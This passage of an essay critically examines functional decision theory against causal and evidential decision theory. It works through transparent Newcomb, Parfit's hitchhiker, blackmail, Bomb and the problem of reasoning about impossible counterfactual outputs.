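Gary Drescher published the simplest case of this kind, the transparent Newcomb problem, in 2006. You can see into both boxes, and there is $1,000 in the first and $1,000,000 in the second. The predictor put the $1,000,000 there if and only if she predicted that you would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full.

CDT recommends taking both boxes, since $1,001,000 is more than $1,000,000. Here EDT does too, because you can already see the million and your act gives you no further evidence about it. Only FDT recommends leaving the $1,000.

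The reason is that FDT doesn't update on what the agent sees, which made no difference in the umbrella case but does here. In the graph that Yudkowsky and Soares draw for this problem, the prediction depends on what the agent's function returns on seeing a full box, and the prediction determines whether the agent sees one. When the agent supposes that its output on seeing a full box is "take both", it considers a world where the predictor foresaw this and probably left the box empty.

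If the predictor is right 99% of the time, and the agent would take both boxes on finding the second one empty, the sums are:

| Output on seeing a full box | Predictor right (99%) | Predictor wrong (1%) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | Full: $1,000,000 | Empty: $1,000 | $990,010 |
| Take both boxes | Empty: $1,000 | Full: $1,001,000 | $11,000 |

(Yudkowsky and Soares print part of the second sum as "$110,00", which is a slip.)

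FDT's other novelty, setting a function's output instead of an act, isn't enough to produce this advice. An agent that set its function's output but held fixed what it had seen would compare $1,001,000 with $1,000,000 and take both boxes. It would still take one box when the second box is opaque, and would still cooperate with its twin. So you can accept FDT's advice about hidden predictions and reject its advice about visible ones.

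### Parfit's hitchhiker

Yudkowsky and Soares concede that most people think you should take both full boxes. They answer with a story from the philosopher Derek Parfit, which they regard as the same problem. An agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers her a lift to the city if she will withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver can't enforce the deal, but she can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Being left to die is as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000. The question is whether the agent should pay once she reaches the city.

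According to CDT and EDT, she shouldn't pay, because the ride is over and paying only makes her poorer. But an agent who knows she will reason like this on arrival can't honestly promise to pay, so the driver will almost certainly leave her in the desert. An agent who follows FDT would pay, so the driver will almost certainly give her the lift.

The payoffs match those in the transparent-boxes case. Suppose the agent starts with $1,001,000, counting her life as $1,000,000 and her bank balance as $1,000. If the driver rescues her and she pays, she has $1,000,000. If the driver rescues her and she keeps her money, she has $1,001,000. If the driver leaves her, she has only the $1,000. FDT's calculations therefore give the same results in both cases.

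Yet many people would pay the driver and also take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares offer two guesses about why. The box story may make the money vivid, while the desert story makes death vivid. Or the hitchhiker's choice may have moral overtones, because refusing to pay would betray someone who saved her life. Either way, they say, we shouldn't put much trust in intuitions this sensitive to framing.

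That seems right about vividness but not about morality. A promise or a debt of gratitude is a reason to pay, and the box case has nothing like it. If the agent would rather lose $1,000 than cheat her rescuer, CDT also recommends paying, and the payoffs no longer match those in the box case. By stipulation, she has no such preference. But the promise may still influence readers' judgement, much as concern for the twin may in the prisoner's dilemma.

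We can test this by removing the driver's benefit. Suppose she gives lifts only to people who she predicts will drop $1,000 down a drain on arrival. FDT's calculation is unchanged, but its advice to give up the money now seems much stranger. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) gives a more gruesome case in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*. Everyone in the world is in a deep sleep. A predictor whose forecasts are 99.9% accurate will wake you only if he forecasts that, thirty years later, you will painfully cut off your own leg for no benefit. Waking is very good for you. According to FDT, you should still cut off your leg when the thirty years have passed.

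Few people will find that attractive, although you owe your waking life to the forecast just as the hitchhiker owes hers. The comparison is imperfect, since most of us value a leg more than $1,000. Still, it suggests that the promise accounts for much of the appeal of paying the driver. If framing makes our intuitions about these two cases unreliable, then the intuition that the hitchhiker should pay is also weak evidence against CDT.

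### Blackmail

The hitchhiker and the agent with two full boxes are at least giving up money for something they already have. The hitchhiker is alive, and the agent can see her million. In blackmail cases, the benefit of being someone who refuses is not being blackmailed, and an agent who has received the letter has already missed out on that benefit.

Yudkowsky and Soares use a case called mechanical blackmail. A blackmailer has information that incriminates you both. She has written a program that will publish it, costing you $1,000,000, unless you wire her $1,000 within 24 hours. She can't stop the program once it is running. She doesn't want to be exposed, so she runs it only if she predicts that you will pay. You have just received her letter demanding the money.

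CDT and EDT both recommend paying, because losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. FDT compares the two outputs your decision procedure could give on receiving such a letter. If the output is "pay", the blackmailer starts the program and you lose $1,000. If it is "refuse", she foresees this and never starts the program, so you lose nothing. FDT therefore recommends refusing.

An agent who follows FDT would never receive a letter from an infallible blackmailer, so the advice only has a practical use if she can err. Let *e* be the chance that she wrongly expects someone to pay who would in fact refuse. Then the expected losses are

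Pay: $1,000

Refuse: *e* × $1,000,000

and refusing is better only if *e* is below 0.1%. At an error rate of 0.09%, refusing costs $900 on average, so FDT recommends it. Yudkowsky and Soares add that their agent would pay at an error rate of 0.011%. That would make the expected loss from refusing just $110, so they presumably mean 0.11%, which makes it $1,100.

FDT therefore tells you to refuse only blackmailers who are good enough at predicting whether people will pay. When one of them misjudges you and writes to you, FDT still tells you to lose $1,000,000 rather than pay $1,000, even though you know her prediction was wrong.

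Schwarz reduces the blackmailer's price to $1. You have committed an indiscretion that would ruin you if it came out, and a single payment will keep it quiet. The blackmailer is an extremely reliable but not infallible predictor, and you are certain you will never face a similar situation again, so refusing can't deter anybody. FDT tells you to refuse because people who refuse rarely get blackmailed. Schwarz asks how that is relevant when "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table," and he thinks you would be insane not to pay.

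If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, FDT recommends refusing to pay the dollar only when the blackmailer wrongly targets fewer than one refuser in a million. If she is less reliable than that, FDT, like CDT, recommends paying. But Schwarz can stipulate that she is as reliable as he likes, and refusing will look no more sensible to someone who has already received the letter.

He also points out an oddity in FDT's case for refusing, which depends almost entirely on situations where no letter comes and there is nothing to refuse. Usually we judge an act by what would happen if we did it. FDT isn't contradicting itself, since it evaluates the output of a function, and a function can have an output for a letter that never arrives. But this helps to explain why its advice sounds like an answer to a different question.

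### A letter about termites

Declining to condition on a letter doesn't always produce strange advice. Consider XOR blackmail, a case Soares and Benja Fallenstein devised in 2015. You have heard a rumour that your house has termites, which would cost you $1,000,000. An honest and infallible predictor finds out whether the rumour is true. She writes to you if and only if exactly one of these holds (the "XOR" in the name): you have no termites and will pay her $1,000 on getting the letter, or you have termites and won't pay. You receive the letter, which explains all this.

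EDT recommends paying. Given the letter, paying means that you have no termites and refusing means that you do, so paying is much better news. Anyone who can predict a follower of EDT can extract money from her by sending letters that are good news if she pays.

CDT and FDT both recommend refusing, but not for the same reason. Under CDT, the termites are either there or not, and paying does nothing about them, so you would only lose $1,000. Under FDT, your output does affect something, namely when the letter comes. Let *t* be the probability of termites before any letter arrives. If your function's output is "pay", you get the letter only when the house is clean, and your expected loss is

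*t* × $1,000,000 + (1 − *t*) × $1,000

If your decision procedure outputs "refuse", you get the letter only when the house is infested, and your expected loss is *t* × $1,000,000. Refusing saves you the expected payment and doesn't change the probability of termites.

Two homeowners with termites, one who follows CDT and one who follows FDT, both keep their $1,000, but they disagree about what would have happened if they had paid. The CDT follower says the letter would still have come and the termites would still be there, which would require an infallible predictor to have made a mistake. The FDT follower says the letter would never have come, which fits the story better.

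Paying can't prevent the termite damage, but in mechanical blackmail, paying $1,000 stops the program from doing damage. CDT therefore recommends refusing only in the termite case, while FDT recommends refusing in both.

### Bomb

The best-known case against FDT's treatment of observations is Bomb, which the philosopher William MacAskill devised in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019).

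You must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Left contains a live bomb, and if you take it you will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor, long dead, ran a simulation of you to see which box you would choose, and put a bomb in Left if and only if she predicted that you would take Right. She errs only once in a trillion trillion times. She left a note explaining that she predicted Right and so put the bomb in Left. You are the last person in the universe and have a happy life ahead of you. You will never meet another agent, and nobody has predicted any of your other choices.

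CDT and EDT recommend paying the $100. FDT recommends Left, because if your function outputs "Left", the simulation almost certainly did too, in which case there is no bomb and you save $100.

The size of the error rate explains why FDT is so insensitive to the horror of the outcome. Let *D* be how bad it is to burn to death, in dollars. The expected losses are roughly

Right: $100

Left: *D* × 10⁻²⁴

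so FDT recommends Left unless *D* is above about $10²⁶, a hundred trillion trillion dollars. Viewed from before the prediction, there is nothing crazy about this. People run far bigger risks of death than one in a trillion trillion to save $100, for instance by driving to a cheaper shop. What is hard to accept is that the advice stays the same once you are looking at the bomb.

MacAskill supports his verdict with a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. If you are certain what state the world is in and what each act would get you, you should choose the act with the highest payoff. You don't need a theory of expected utility for that, since there is no uncertainty to average over. FDT violates the principle in Bomb and in the transparent Newcomb problem, where following FDT means giving up $1,000 rather than your life. One could object that nobody should be completely certain of a matter of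 fact. MacAskill answers that you are certain of whatever is part of your evidence, and that a similar principle for near-certainty would support his verdict just as well.

However, as a commenter on MacAskill's post noticed, the story doesn't specify what the simulated you sees. Suppose the simulation sees an empty Left box. Then the sensible rule is to take Left if it is empty and Right if it holds a bomb. The simulation takes Left, so a bomb can turn up only if the predictor makes a mistake. In that version, a theory of FDT's kind also recommends Right when you see the bomb. The objection works only if the predictor forecast what you would do *on seeing the bomb*.

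Elias Schmied (2026) closes the gap in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* with a version called Bomb*, in which the predictor forecast your response to exactly what you now see. He also replaces the $100 fee with a glitter bomb that would take hours to clean up, since a fee makes less sense for the last person in the universe. FDT still recommends burning to death over cleaning up the glitter.

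### Does it matter that the case almost never arises?

Defenders of FDT mostly accept this result and deny that it is a defect. Heighn (2021), in *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory*, replies that people who would take Left find no bomb there and keep their $100 in all but one of a trillion trillion cases. Heighn borrows a comparison from the commenter Vaniver, who likens faulting FDT here to calling airline passengers morons because their plane happened to crash, when they should be judged by what they knew when they boarded.

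But the passengers didn't know that the plane would crash, and you do know about the bomb. A closer comparison is a passenger who learns at the gate that the plane will crash, and boards because flying is usually safe.

In his comments on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, Abram Demski, who defends theories similar to FDT, compares the complaint about Bomb to that of a gambler who took a bet at a trillion trillion to one in his favour, lost, and now calls the bet irrational. Demski judges a choice by its expected utility according to the probabilities that define the problem, before anyone has observed anything. MacAskill had objected that, if you used to expect to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, this standard would tell you to choose avocado even after you had tasted both and found that you prefer hummus. Demski replies that it wouldn't, because even by the old probabilities,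 the best rule is to eat whichever you turn out to like.

That answers the sandwich example, since FDT doesn't ignore evidence. Its advice is odd only when a predictor has responded to what you would do with the evidence. The comparison with the gambler is less successful, because he has already lost his stake and you haven't. If he could still take his money back after seeing the dice, he should, unless he had bound himself not to. Demski could answer that a predictor wouldn't have offered such good odds to someone who takes his money back. That is true, but the predictor has already made her offer.

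Demski also argues that the history can't be left out. If MacAskill had described only a box with a bomb and a box that costs $100, FDT would recommend Right. Adding the predictor changes the recommendation, and describing her means describing all the other ways things could have gone. Demski therefore holds that a decision problem should always include a definite account of how agents come to be in it, and that we should judge agents by how they do under that whole arrangement. This makes FDT's standard coherent, but it doesn't show that someone who already knows how the arrangement turned out should keep applying it.

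Bentham's Bulldog therefore sees no defence in the rarity of the case. However unlikely the bomb was, at the moment of choice you have no uncertainty about it. Functional decision theorists have complained to him that "for no benefit" is a loaded way to describe taking Left, since being disposed to take it is very beneficial. He answers that the phrase describes the act, and the act gets you nothing. An earlier rejoinder to Heighn, *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, makes the same separation. Everyone agrees that the kind of person who one-boxes does better on average, but decision theory is about which choice is rational. (Whether a theory's success on average is evidence that its advice is rational is a larger dispute, and it concerns far more than these cases.)

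### Could you be the simulation?

Some defenders question whether you are facing a real bomb. A commenter on Heighn's post argues that Bomb misleads people who haven't read much about such theories, because they assume the situation is real. According to the commenter, if you would take Left, the situation is almost entirely a figment of the predictor's imagination, and your "choice" is just what your algorithm returns when she runs it on that input. Another commenter objects that if something is happening to you, it is real.

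A more concrete version is that, for all you know, you are the simulation. In that case nothing will burn you, and choosing Left saves the real you from both the bomb and the $100 fee. Bentham's Bulldog has two answers. We can stipulate that the simulation isn't conscious, in which case you know you aren't it. And if you were the simulation and cared only about yourself, you would have no reason to care what happens to the person outside the simulation.

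The second answer is stronger. The commenter who asked what the simulation sees reaches the same conclusion, despite being sympathetic to theories like FDT. Suppose you can't tell whether you are real, and you care only about whoever you turn out to be. If you are the simulation, you vanish after choosing, so your choice doesn't matter. If you are real, Left kills you. So you should choose Right. The reply therefore helps FDT only if the agent cares about its copies as much as about itself. That may be reasonable for some agents, but most people facing a bomb wouldn't feel that way. Schwarz answered a reader's similar argument about blackmail by saying that he was sure he was the real version of himself, and that nothing he did could make him hypothetical.

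### Keeping a commitment

In July 2026, Schmied tried to keep FDT's recommendations while giving up the claim that they are rational choices. Nearly everyone agrees that if you could bind yourself in advance to refuse a blackmailer who reads people well, you should. Schmied suggests making a general commitment now to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to, and calls this "the great commitment". Someone who has made it pays the driver in the city because she has become a person who keeps such commitments, even though she can see that paying gets her nothing.

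In Bomb*, Schmied imagines such a person weeping, raging at the dead predictor, reaching for the glitter bomb and finding that she can't take it. She takes Left out of loyalty to her past self. Schmied wants to make it conceivable that a real person would do this, but he accepts that her choice remains counterintuitive and that only experience could show whether anyone's commitment would hold with so much at stake.

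Schmied's proposal does make taking Left look somewhat less like a blunder, since we admire people who keep their word at great personal sacrifice even after the reason for giving it has gone. But he concedes most of what Bentham's Bulldog and MacAskill wanted. He describes decision theory as being about which choices are rational, and "commitment theory" as being about how to make our future selves choose irrationally when that benefits us. A causal decision theorist can accept all of this. Schmied doesn't think the framing works in the end. He suspects that showing that taking Left is *correct* will require answering metaphysical questions, such as whether other possible realities count, and on those he sides with FDT's defenders.

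The proposal also covers fewer people than FDT does. FDT recommends Left to anyone whose response the predictor modelled, including someone who had never heard of decision theory until she read the note. The proposal doesn't cover her, because she has made no commitment to keep. The commenter who raised the problem of the simulation imagines her saying that it is rational for her to choose Right, since she never bound herself and cares about her own survival. The commenter admits to not being sure how to reply.

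## How can an agent reason about an output its algorithm cannot give?

To follow FDT, an agent has to compare its options by supposing, for each one, that its decision function returns that option on its current input. But a deterministic function has only one possible output for each input, so if the agent's function returns "one box" in Newcomb's problem, there is no possible world in which it returns "both boxes" there. The agent still has to suppose that it does to work out what two-boxing would be worth.

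Choosing means comparing at least two options, and all but one of them are impossible in this sense. The agent just doesn't know yet which one isn't. (Under CDT, it supposes only that its body does something different, which looks more innocent, though Yudkowsky and Soares dispute that it is.)

### Closest worlds

The standard account of sentences like "if A were so, B would be so" comes from Robert Stalnaker (1968) and David Lewis (1973). You take the possible worlds where A is true, pick the ones most like the actual world, and check whether B is true in all of them. "If you had missed the train, you would have been late" is true if you are late in every world where you miss the train and little else is different.

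When A is impossible, there are no worlds where A is true, so the conditional "if A were true, B would be true" holds whatever B is. Philosophers call such a conditional vacuously true. So if your function in fact returns "one box", it is true that if it returned "both boxes", the opaque box would be empty, and equally true that the box would be full.

An agent can't calculate with that. Expected utility weights each outcome by the probability that it would result. If every conditional about the impossible option is certainly true, all four payoffs in Newcomb's problem get probability 1, and two-boxing is worth

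$1,001,000 + $1,000,000 + $1,000 + $0 = $2,002,000

which is exactly twice the most that anyone can win. The agent would rate any option its function doesn't return above the one it does.

In *Counterpossibles*, Williamson defends the standard account with an argument that assumes very little. The truth of "if A were so, B would be so" should depend only on which worlds make A true and which of those also make B true. If A is impossible, there are no worlds of either sort. So conditionals with impossible "if" parts must be either all true or all false. But "if A were so, A would be so" is surely true, so they are all true.

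Some conditionals with impossible antecedents sound false, and Williamson explains most of these cases by distinguishing what is true from what is worth saying. On his view, it is true that if Hobbes had squared the circle, he would have become Lord Chancellor. But someone who knows why this is true would do better to say that Hobbes couldn't have squared the circle, because mentioning the office suggests a political connection that doesn't exist. Williamson attributes the most persistent cases to a sometimes misleading rule of thumb that people use to judge conditionals.

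This doesn't help an agent weighing its options, because the agent needs the conditionals to differ in truth or probability, not just in how odd they would be to say. Still, FDT could survive even if Williamson is right about English. Yudkowsky and Soares treat hypotheticals as notes on scratch paper, so they need a rule for altering a model, and the ordinary meaning of "would" may be the wrong place to look for it.

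### Impossible worlds

The main rival account adds impossible worlds, which are ways things couldn't have been. Daniel Nolan developed it in 1997, and Francesco Berto and colleagues defended a version in 2018. Nolan's example also concerns Hobbes. Suppose he had managed to square the circle without telling anyone. Ill children living high in the Andes surely would not have cared. There are impossible worlds where he succeeds and the children are delighted, and others where they never hear of it. The second kind are more like our world, so "they would have cared" is false on this account.

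We then have to specify which impossible worlds are closest. In some worlds where your function returns "both boxes" when you run it, it also returns "both boxes" when the predictor runs it. In others, it still returns "one box" when the predictor runs it, as it actually does. FDT requires the first kind to be closer, even though the second kind preserves more of the visible facts, including what is in the box. Impossible worlds therefore allow for FDT's conditionals but don't show that they are correct.

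The best evidence that such conditionals can be false comes from the theory of computation. A problem is algorithmically decidable if a computer following fixed rules could answer every question of that kind correctly in finite time. In 1936, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing discovered that some problems are mathematically impossible to decide this way, however fast the computer. Examples include the validity problem (which sentences of a standard logical language are valid), the halting problem (which programs eventually stop) and arithmetical truth (which sentences of arithmetic are true).

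Yet textbooks on the subject ask what else we could solve if we could solve one of these. Jenny (2018), in *Counterpossibles in Science*, compares two answers:

If the validity problem were decidable, the halting problem would be decidable too.

If the validity problem were decidable, arithmetical truth would be decidable too.

It is true that if an algorithm could decide validity, an algorithm could decide the halting problem. It is false that if an algorithm could decide validity, an algorithm could decide arithmetical truth. A computer connected to an "oracle", a device that correctly answers any question about validity, could answer every halting question but could not work out every truth of arithmetic. On the standard account, both conditionals would be true and any undecidable problem would reduce to any other, so the theory of which problems reduce to which would have nothing to study.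 Jenny thinks philosophers should give up their account of conditionals before they tell an established branch of mathematics that it has no subject.

One could reply that the results about oracles are ordinary theorems that suppose nothing impossible, and that "if we could solve" is just a colourful way of stating them. Jenny answers that the conditional is what reducibility means, and that oracle machines are a model of it. Another reply is that the supposition isn't impossible. Timothy Chow objected on a mailing list that Jenny relies on the controversial claim that the Church-Turing thesis holds in every possible world. (The thesis is that Turing's idealised machines can decide anything any algorithm can.) Jenny (2016), in *Counterfactuals in relative computability theory*, answered that he meant possibility in the orthodox philosophical sense. His later paper adds that algorithms are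 abstract objects, which exist necessarily or not at all.

This is somewhat encouraging for FDT. An oracle lets you suppose something impossible in a disciplined way. You stipulate a replacement for one component, leave the rest of the machine unchanged, and work out what the machine can then do. But the mathematics specifies exactly what the oracle affects, whereas an agent following FDT has no comparable theory of what its own output affects.

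### The $5 and the $10

An agent could try to deduce what would follow from each output using the material conditional of formal logic. In this sense, "if A then B" is false only when A is true and B is false, so it is true whenever A is false.

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, show what can go wrong, using a problem that should be trivial. A program must take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it wants as much money as possible. It has its own source code and that of its surroundings, which just hand over whichever bill it picks. It spends some time looking for a proof of a statement of the form

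if I take $5, I get *x*, and if I take $10, I get *y*

where *x* is more than *y*. If it finds one, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

Let S be the statement "if I take $5, I get $5, and if I take $10, I get $0". If S has a proof, then S is true. Given enough time, the program finds the proof, takes the $5 and gets $5, so the first half of S is true. The second half is a material conditional, and it is true because its "if" part is false, since the program doesn't take the $10.

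The program can prove all of that. Martin Löb showed in a 1955 paper that a formal system of this kind can prove S if it can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true". So S has a proof, and the program finds it and takes the $5.

The program has made no logical mistake. It leaves the $10 because taking it would bring nothing, and this is true only because the program leaves the $10. Giving the program more time makes things worse, because it can then find the proof. A program that starts with the shortest proofs, and takes whichever bill they favour, gets the $10 here, because it is very easy to prove that each bill is worth its face value. But if the surroundings are harder to predict, the shortest proof may be spurious.

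Soares and Fallenstein (2015) found in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that the same flaw can make an impossible option look too good. They describe a procedure that goes through the outcomes from best to worst and recommends the first policy for which it can prove "if the agent's algorithm returns this policy, this outcome follows". If the algorithm always returns "Low", and High, Medium and Low are worth 3, 2 and 1, the procedure may recommend Medium. The algorithm provably never returns "Medium", so the procedure can prove that Medium would bring 3.

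The procedure is safe when it evaluates its own choice. If it could prove that it wouldn't choose some policy, it would choose that policy, and the statement it had proved would be false. That can't happen as long as arithmetic is consistent. But the procedure needs a machine that can tell whether any given statement has a proof, which no real computer can do. It also gives no sensible answer about what the "Low" program would have got by choosing High. Soares and Fallenstein wonder whether that question even makes sense, and whether a rock with "Low" written on it would count as an agent.

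### What else would be different?

Mathematicians suppose impossible things when they prove something by contradiction. For example, they suppose that there is a largest prime, then infer that the product of all the primes, plus one, would be a larger prime. They accept that each step follows, including the absurd last one. Schwarz observes in *On Functional Decision Theory* that FDT is doomed if its suppositions work this way, because any conclusion would follow from an impossible supposition. If FDT recommended two-boxing, the opaque box would be empty, but it would also contain a million and a round square.

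Jenny's example is a partial answer. Specialists in computability don't accept that arithmetical truth would be decidable if the validity problem were, although they could derive this from the contradiction that the supposition leads to. So mathematicians can also suppose something impossible without accepting everything they could derive from it, and FDT needs this kind of supposition.

Schwarz also doubts that the agent's probabilities would remain coherent. An agent that supposes its function returns "both boxes" presumably still knows basic arithmetic, since it couldn't calculate anything if it were unsure whether 0 = 1. But basic arithmetic entails that the function returns "one box". The agent is then certain of some premises and certain that something they entail is false, which the laws of probability forbid.

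That threatens part of the case for FDT. Joyce's theorem about expected utility, which Yudkowsky and Soares borrow for FDT, requires beliefs to stay coherent under supposition. It also requires, roughly, that an act be certain on the supposition used to evaluate it. Schwarz thinks FDT fails this second requirement too, because if your function returns "refuse" for the blackmail letter, you probably never get a letter and so never perform the act of refusing.

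Kocurek's *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* responds to the charge of incoherence by distinguishing the logical words an agent uses within a supposition from those we use to describe the agent. If someone imagines that it is both raining and not raining, the sentence "it is raining and it is not raining" has probability 1 within that supposition. But we can still sort the imagined scenarios into those where the sentence "it is raining" holds and those where it doesn't, and no scenario belongs to both groups. Probabilities assigned to those groups obey the usual laws, however strange the scenarios are.

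This seems right, but it doesn't deal with the refusal that never happens. Defenders of FDT could try defining the agent's preferences over outputs instead of acts, since an output is certain on the supposition that the function returns it. They would then need to prove the theorem again for outputs. For now, Joyce's theorem gives FDT less support than Yudkowsky and Soares claim.

Schwarz's most awkward question is what to hold fixed when we suppose a different output. If you had missed the 8:15 train, the French Revolution would still have happened, because we make the change at the station and leave earlier history alone. A function's output has no date or place, so we can't choose what to hold fixed in the same way. Say your function returns "one box" both when the transparent box holds $1,000 and when it holds $1,001. If you see $1,000 and suppose that the function returns "both boxes"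 for that amount, it is unclear whether its output for $1,001 changes too.

If supposing a different output in one problem also changes the algorithm's output in another, Schwarz points out, FDT will sometimes recommend an act because of the advantages of a different act in a different problem. Holding the other output fixed also causes trouble. If a slightly misinformed predictor modelled you facing $1,001 instead of $1,000, her forecast would no longer vary with your output, and FDT would recommend taking both boxes because of a one-dollar error.

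MacAskill thinks far more would have to change. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, he tries to imagine the closest world in which 6288 + 1048 isn't 7336. The laws of nature rely on mathematics, and if one mathematical truth fails, either mathematics as a whole is radically different or every statement is true. He therefore ends up imagining worlds without atoms or electrons, and so without anything of value. An agent who reasoned this way would consider every output worthless except the one it expected to give, so it would give that one, much like the program whose own reasoning leads it to take the $5.

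### Supplying the graph

Yudkowsky and Soares use the name "true" for the operator they would ideally have, which imposes a logical sentence on the agent's probabilities. With it, FDT would pick the output *a* that maximises

E(V | true(FDT(P, x) = a))

with V, P and x as in FDT's usual formula. To define the operator, somebody would have to settle, for any false sentence whatever, which truths go and which stay, and Schwarz's and MacAskill's questions show how hard that is.

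They instead apply Pearl's "do" to a ready-made graph, which works rather like editing a spreadsheet. If you type 9000 into a cell that used to contain the formula 6288 + 1048, the spreadsheet recalculates the cells that refer to that one and leaves the others as they were. No contradiction spreads, because the procedure never deduces anything from a false sentence. MacAskill's electrons are also unaffected, provided the graph has no arrow leading to them from the agent's function.

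This is enough for the standard test cases, where it is clear how to draw the graph. But it doesn't settle whether there should be an arrow between your answer for $1,000 and your answer for $1,001. How an agent could find such arrows is a separate problem. MacAskill complains that, without an account of the dependence, FDT is less a new decision theory than "a promissory note".

Yudkowsky and Soares also reply that an agent never needs a general theory of impossible suppositions, only answers to questions such as how this predictor's forecast would change if the agent's algorithm returned something else. People often notice when someone is predicting them, and can think about what their choices imply for the prediction. This is a fair answer to MacAskill, since an agent choosing between boxes doesn't need to know how electrons would behave if arithmetic were different. It is a weaker answer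 to Schwarz, because his question about other decision problems is one of the few that FDT does have to answer.

### Reasoning before the proof

Yudkowsky and Soares call the difficulty technical because mathematicians already reason about unproved conjectures. Their examples are the twin prime conjecture, that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two, and the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how the primes are distributed. Nobody had settled either when they wrote in 2017, so a mathematician who supposed one of them false might unknowingly have been supposing something impossible.

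An agent that is still deciding hasn't worked out what its function returns, so it can treat each output as possible, just as a mathematician can treat a conjecture as possibly true or false before proving it. But if the agent becomes certain before it decides that it won't take the $10, the probability of getting $10 given that it takes the $10 is 0/0, which is undefined.

Soares and Fallenstein wrote in 2015 that there was no satisfactory theory of this sort of uncertainty. A year later, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI published logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. The probabilities can be treated as prices for bets on the statements, and the method guarantees that no efficiently computable betting strategy can make unlimited profits at those prices while risking only a limited amount. A logical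 inductor can therefore learn to give a probability of about 10% to the claim that a distant digit of π is a 7, long before it calculates the digit.

That gives an agent reasonable beliefs about what its function will return, but not about what would happen if the function returned something else. EDT uses conditional probabilities, such as the probability of getting $0 *given* that you take the $10. If you hardly ever take the $10, you have little experience to keep that probability sensible. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* looks for solutions that fully respect logic, so the agent can't simply refuse to become certain. It must assign probability 1 to what it proves and 0 to what it refutes.

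Demski and Garrabrant still listed logical counterfactuals as an open problem in 2019. They warn that adding some uncertainty often doesn't help, because an agent that is 95% sure it faces the $5 and $10 problem can still find the spurious proof for that case. A better remedy is to make the agent act at random occasionally, so that it learns what each option yields. This works for the $5 and $10 problem if the agent faces similar choices often enough and can't tell when it is about to act randomly.

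Learning from random acts works less well when others respond to what the agent is like. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a would-be security guard whose interviewer is a superb judge of character. The interviewer might not foresee a single random theft, or might dismiss it as an anomaly not worth punishing, so stealing at random could turn out well. But an applicant who stole as a normal practice would not get the job. What an agent learns from its random acts can therefore mislead it about its deliberate ones, which are what the predictor forecasts in Newcomb's problem.

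### Supposing something possible

The agent might avoid impossible suppositions by asking what would happen if it made its decisions with a *different* function. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a variant of FDT, FDT′, that works this way. The agent goes through a list of functions, finds the one that would serve it best, and takes the action that function would output. This supposition is possible because the agent could have run a different function.

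They argue that the variant doesn't help. The agent really runs a function, *d*, that goes through the list but isn't on it, and the predictor has modelled *d*. If the agent imagines running "always take one box" while the predictor's model of *d* stays the same, the forecast doesn't change, and two-boxing looks better by $1,000. To change the forecast, the agent has to imagine an impossible case in which *d* behaves like "always take one box".

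This argument assumes that the predictor would still have modelled *d*. Schwarz suggests a supposition on which the predictor would not have done so: "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in the present decision problem." Some possible agents choose A. If you had been one of them all along, the predictor would have studied someone who chooses A, and would probably have forecast A.

Kocurek, who prefers CDT, develops the same idea. "My decision algorithm" can refer to one particular function or to whichever function I happen to run, just as "the tallest person in the room" refers to different people in different rooms. On the second reading, my algorithm could have returned "both boxes", because I could have run a different function. Kocurek argues that this reading is enough for FDT to recommend one-boxing, smoking in the lesion case and staying in Damascus.

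He also thinks it suits people better, because few of us know exactly which function describes how we decide. Impossible suppositions return only for an agent that is certain which function it runs and would remain certain even on the supposition that it chose differently. A program that can read its own source code might be such an agent, and Soares and Fallenstein had artificial agents of this kind in mind.

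For everyone else, the substitute looks worthwhile, but it seems to change FDT's advice in one sort of case. If somebody made your twin by copying you, your twin would have been different if you had been a different kind of agent before the copying. Suppose instead that you are playing the prisoner's dilemma against an alien that arrived at your exact algorithm independently, and whose species has never had any contact with ours. If you had been a different kind of agent, the alien would have been just as it is. With Schwarz's supposition you should therefore defect, as CDT recommends. Yudkowsky and Soares's version still recommends cooperating, because it changes the function's output wherever anyone runs it.

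## Does causal decision theory also rely on impossible suppositions?

Under CDT, you only have to suppose that you act differently than you actually do, not that a function returns something it can't return. Yudkowsky and Soares think acting differently can be impossible too, and they accuse CDT of "impossible interventions".

In their example, Carl follows CDT and faces a perfect predictor in Newcomb's problem. He takes both boxes and leaves with $1,000. If you ask him what would have happened if he had taken only the opaque box, he says he would have left with nothing, because he imagines his act changing while the box stays empty. He is therefore supposing that the perfect predictor would have made a mistake, and only about the decision he is considering.

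Carl's story contradicts something he knows, but so do suppositions that Yudkowsky and Soares approve of. In their cosmic ray case, you could tell an agent who follows FDT that she takes the $100 only when a ray has struck her. She ignores you, imagines taking the $100 with no ray, and takes it. Yudkowsky and Soares praise her for breaking a merely statistical correlation. Their complaint about Carl must therefore be that he should keep the link between an act and a good forecast of it, and whether he should is what the two theories disagree about. Carl can reply that a perfect record shows how often the predictor has been right, not what would have happened if he had acted differently.

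That reply is weaker if the predictor couldn't have been wrong. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of Death in Damascus, the world is deterministic, and Death works out where you will go from a detailed observation of its past state. If you go to Aleppo, you don't stay in Damascus in any world with the same past and laws. Yet under CDT, you evaluate staying by supposing that you stay and that Death's appointment book still lists Aleppo.

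### When the past and the laws settle the act

The problem also arises without a predictor if the laws of nature are deterministic, meaning that they and the complete state of the world at one time fix its state at every other time. If you are about to raise your hand in such a world, then supposing that you lower it instead requires supposing a different past or a broken law. But CDT tells you to hold fixed whatever you can't causally influence, which includes both the past and the laws. Schwarz pointed out this conflict in a 2014 blog post, *Decision-making under determinism*.

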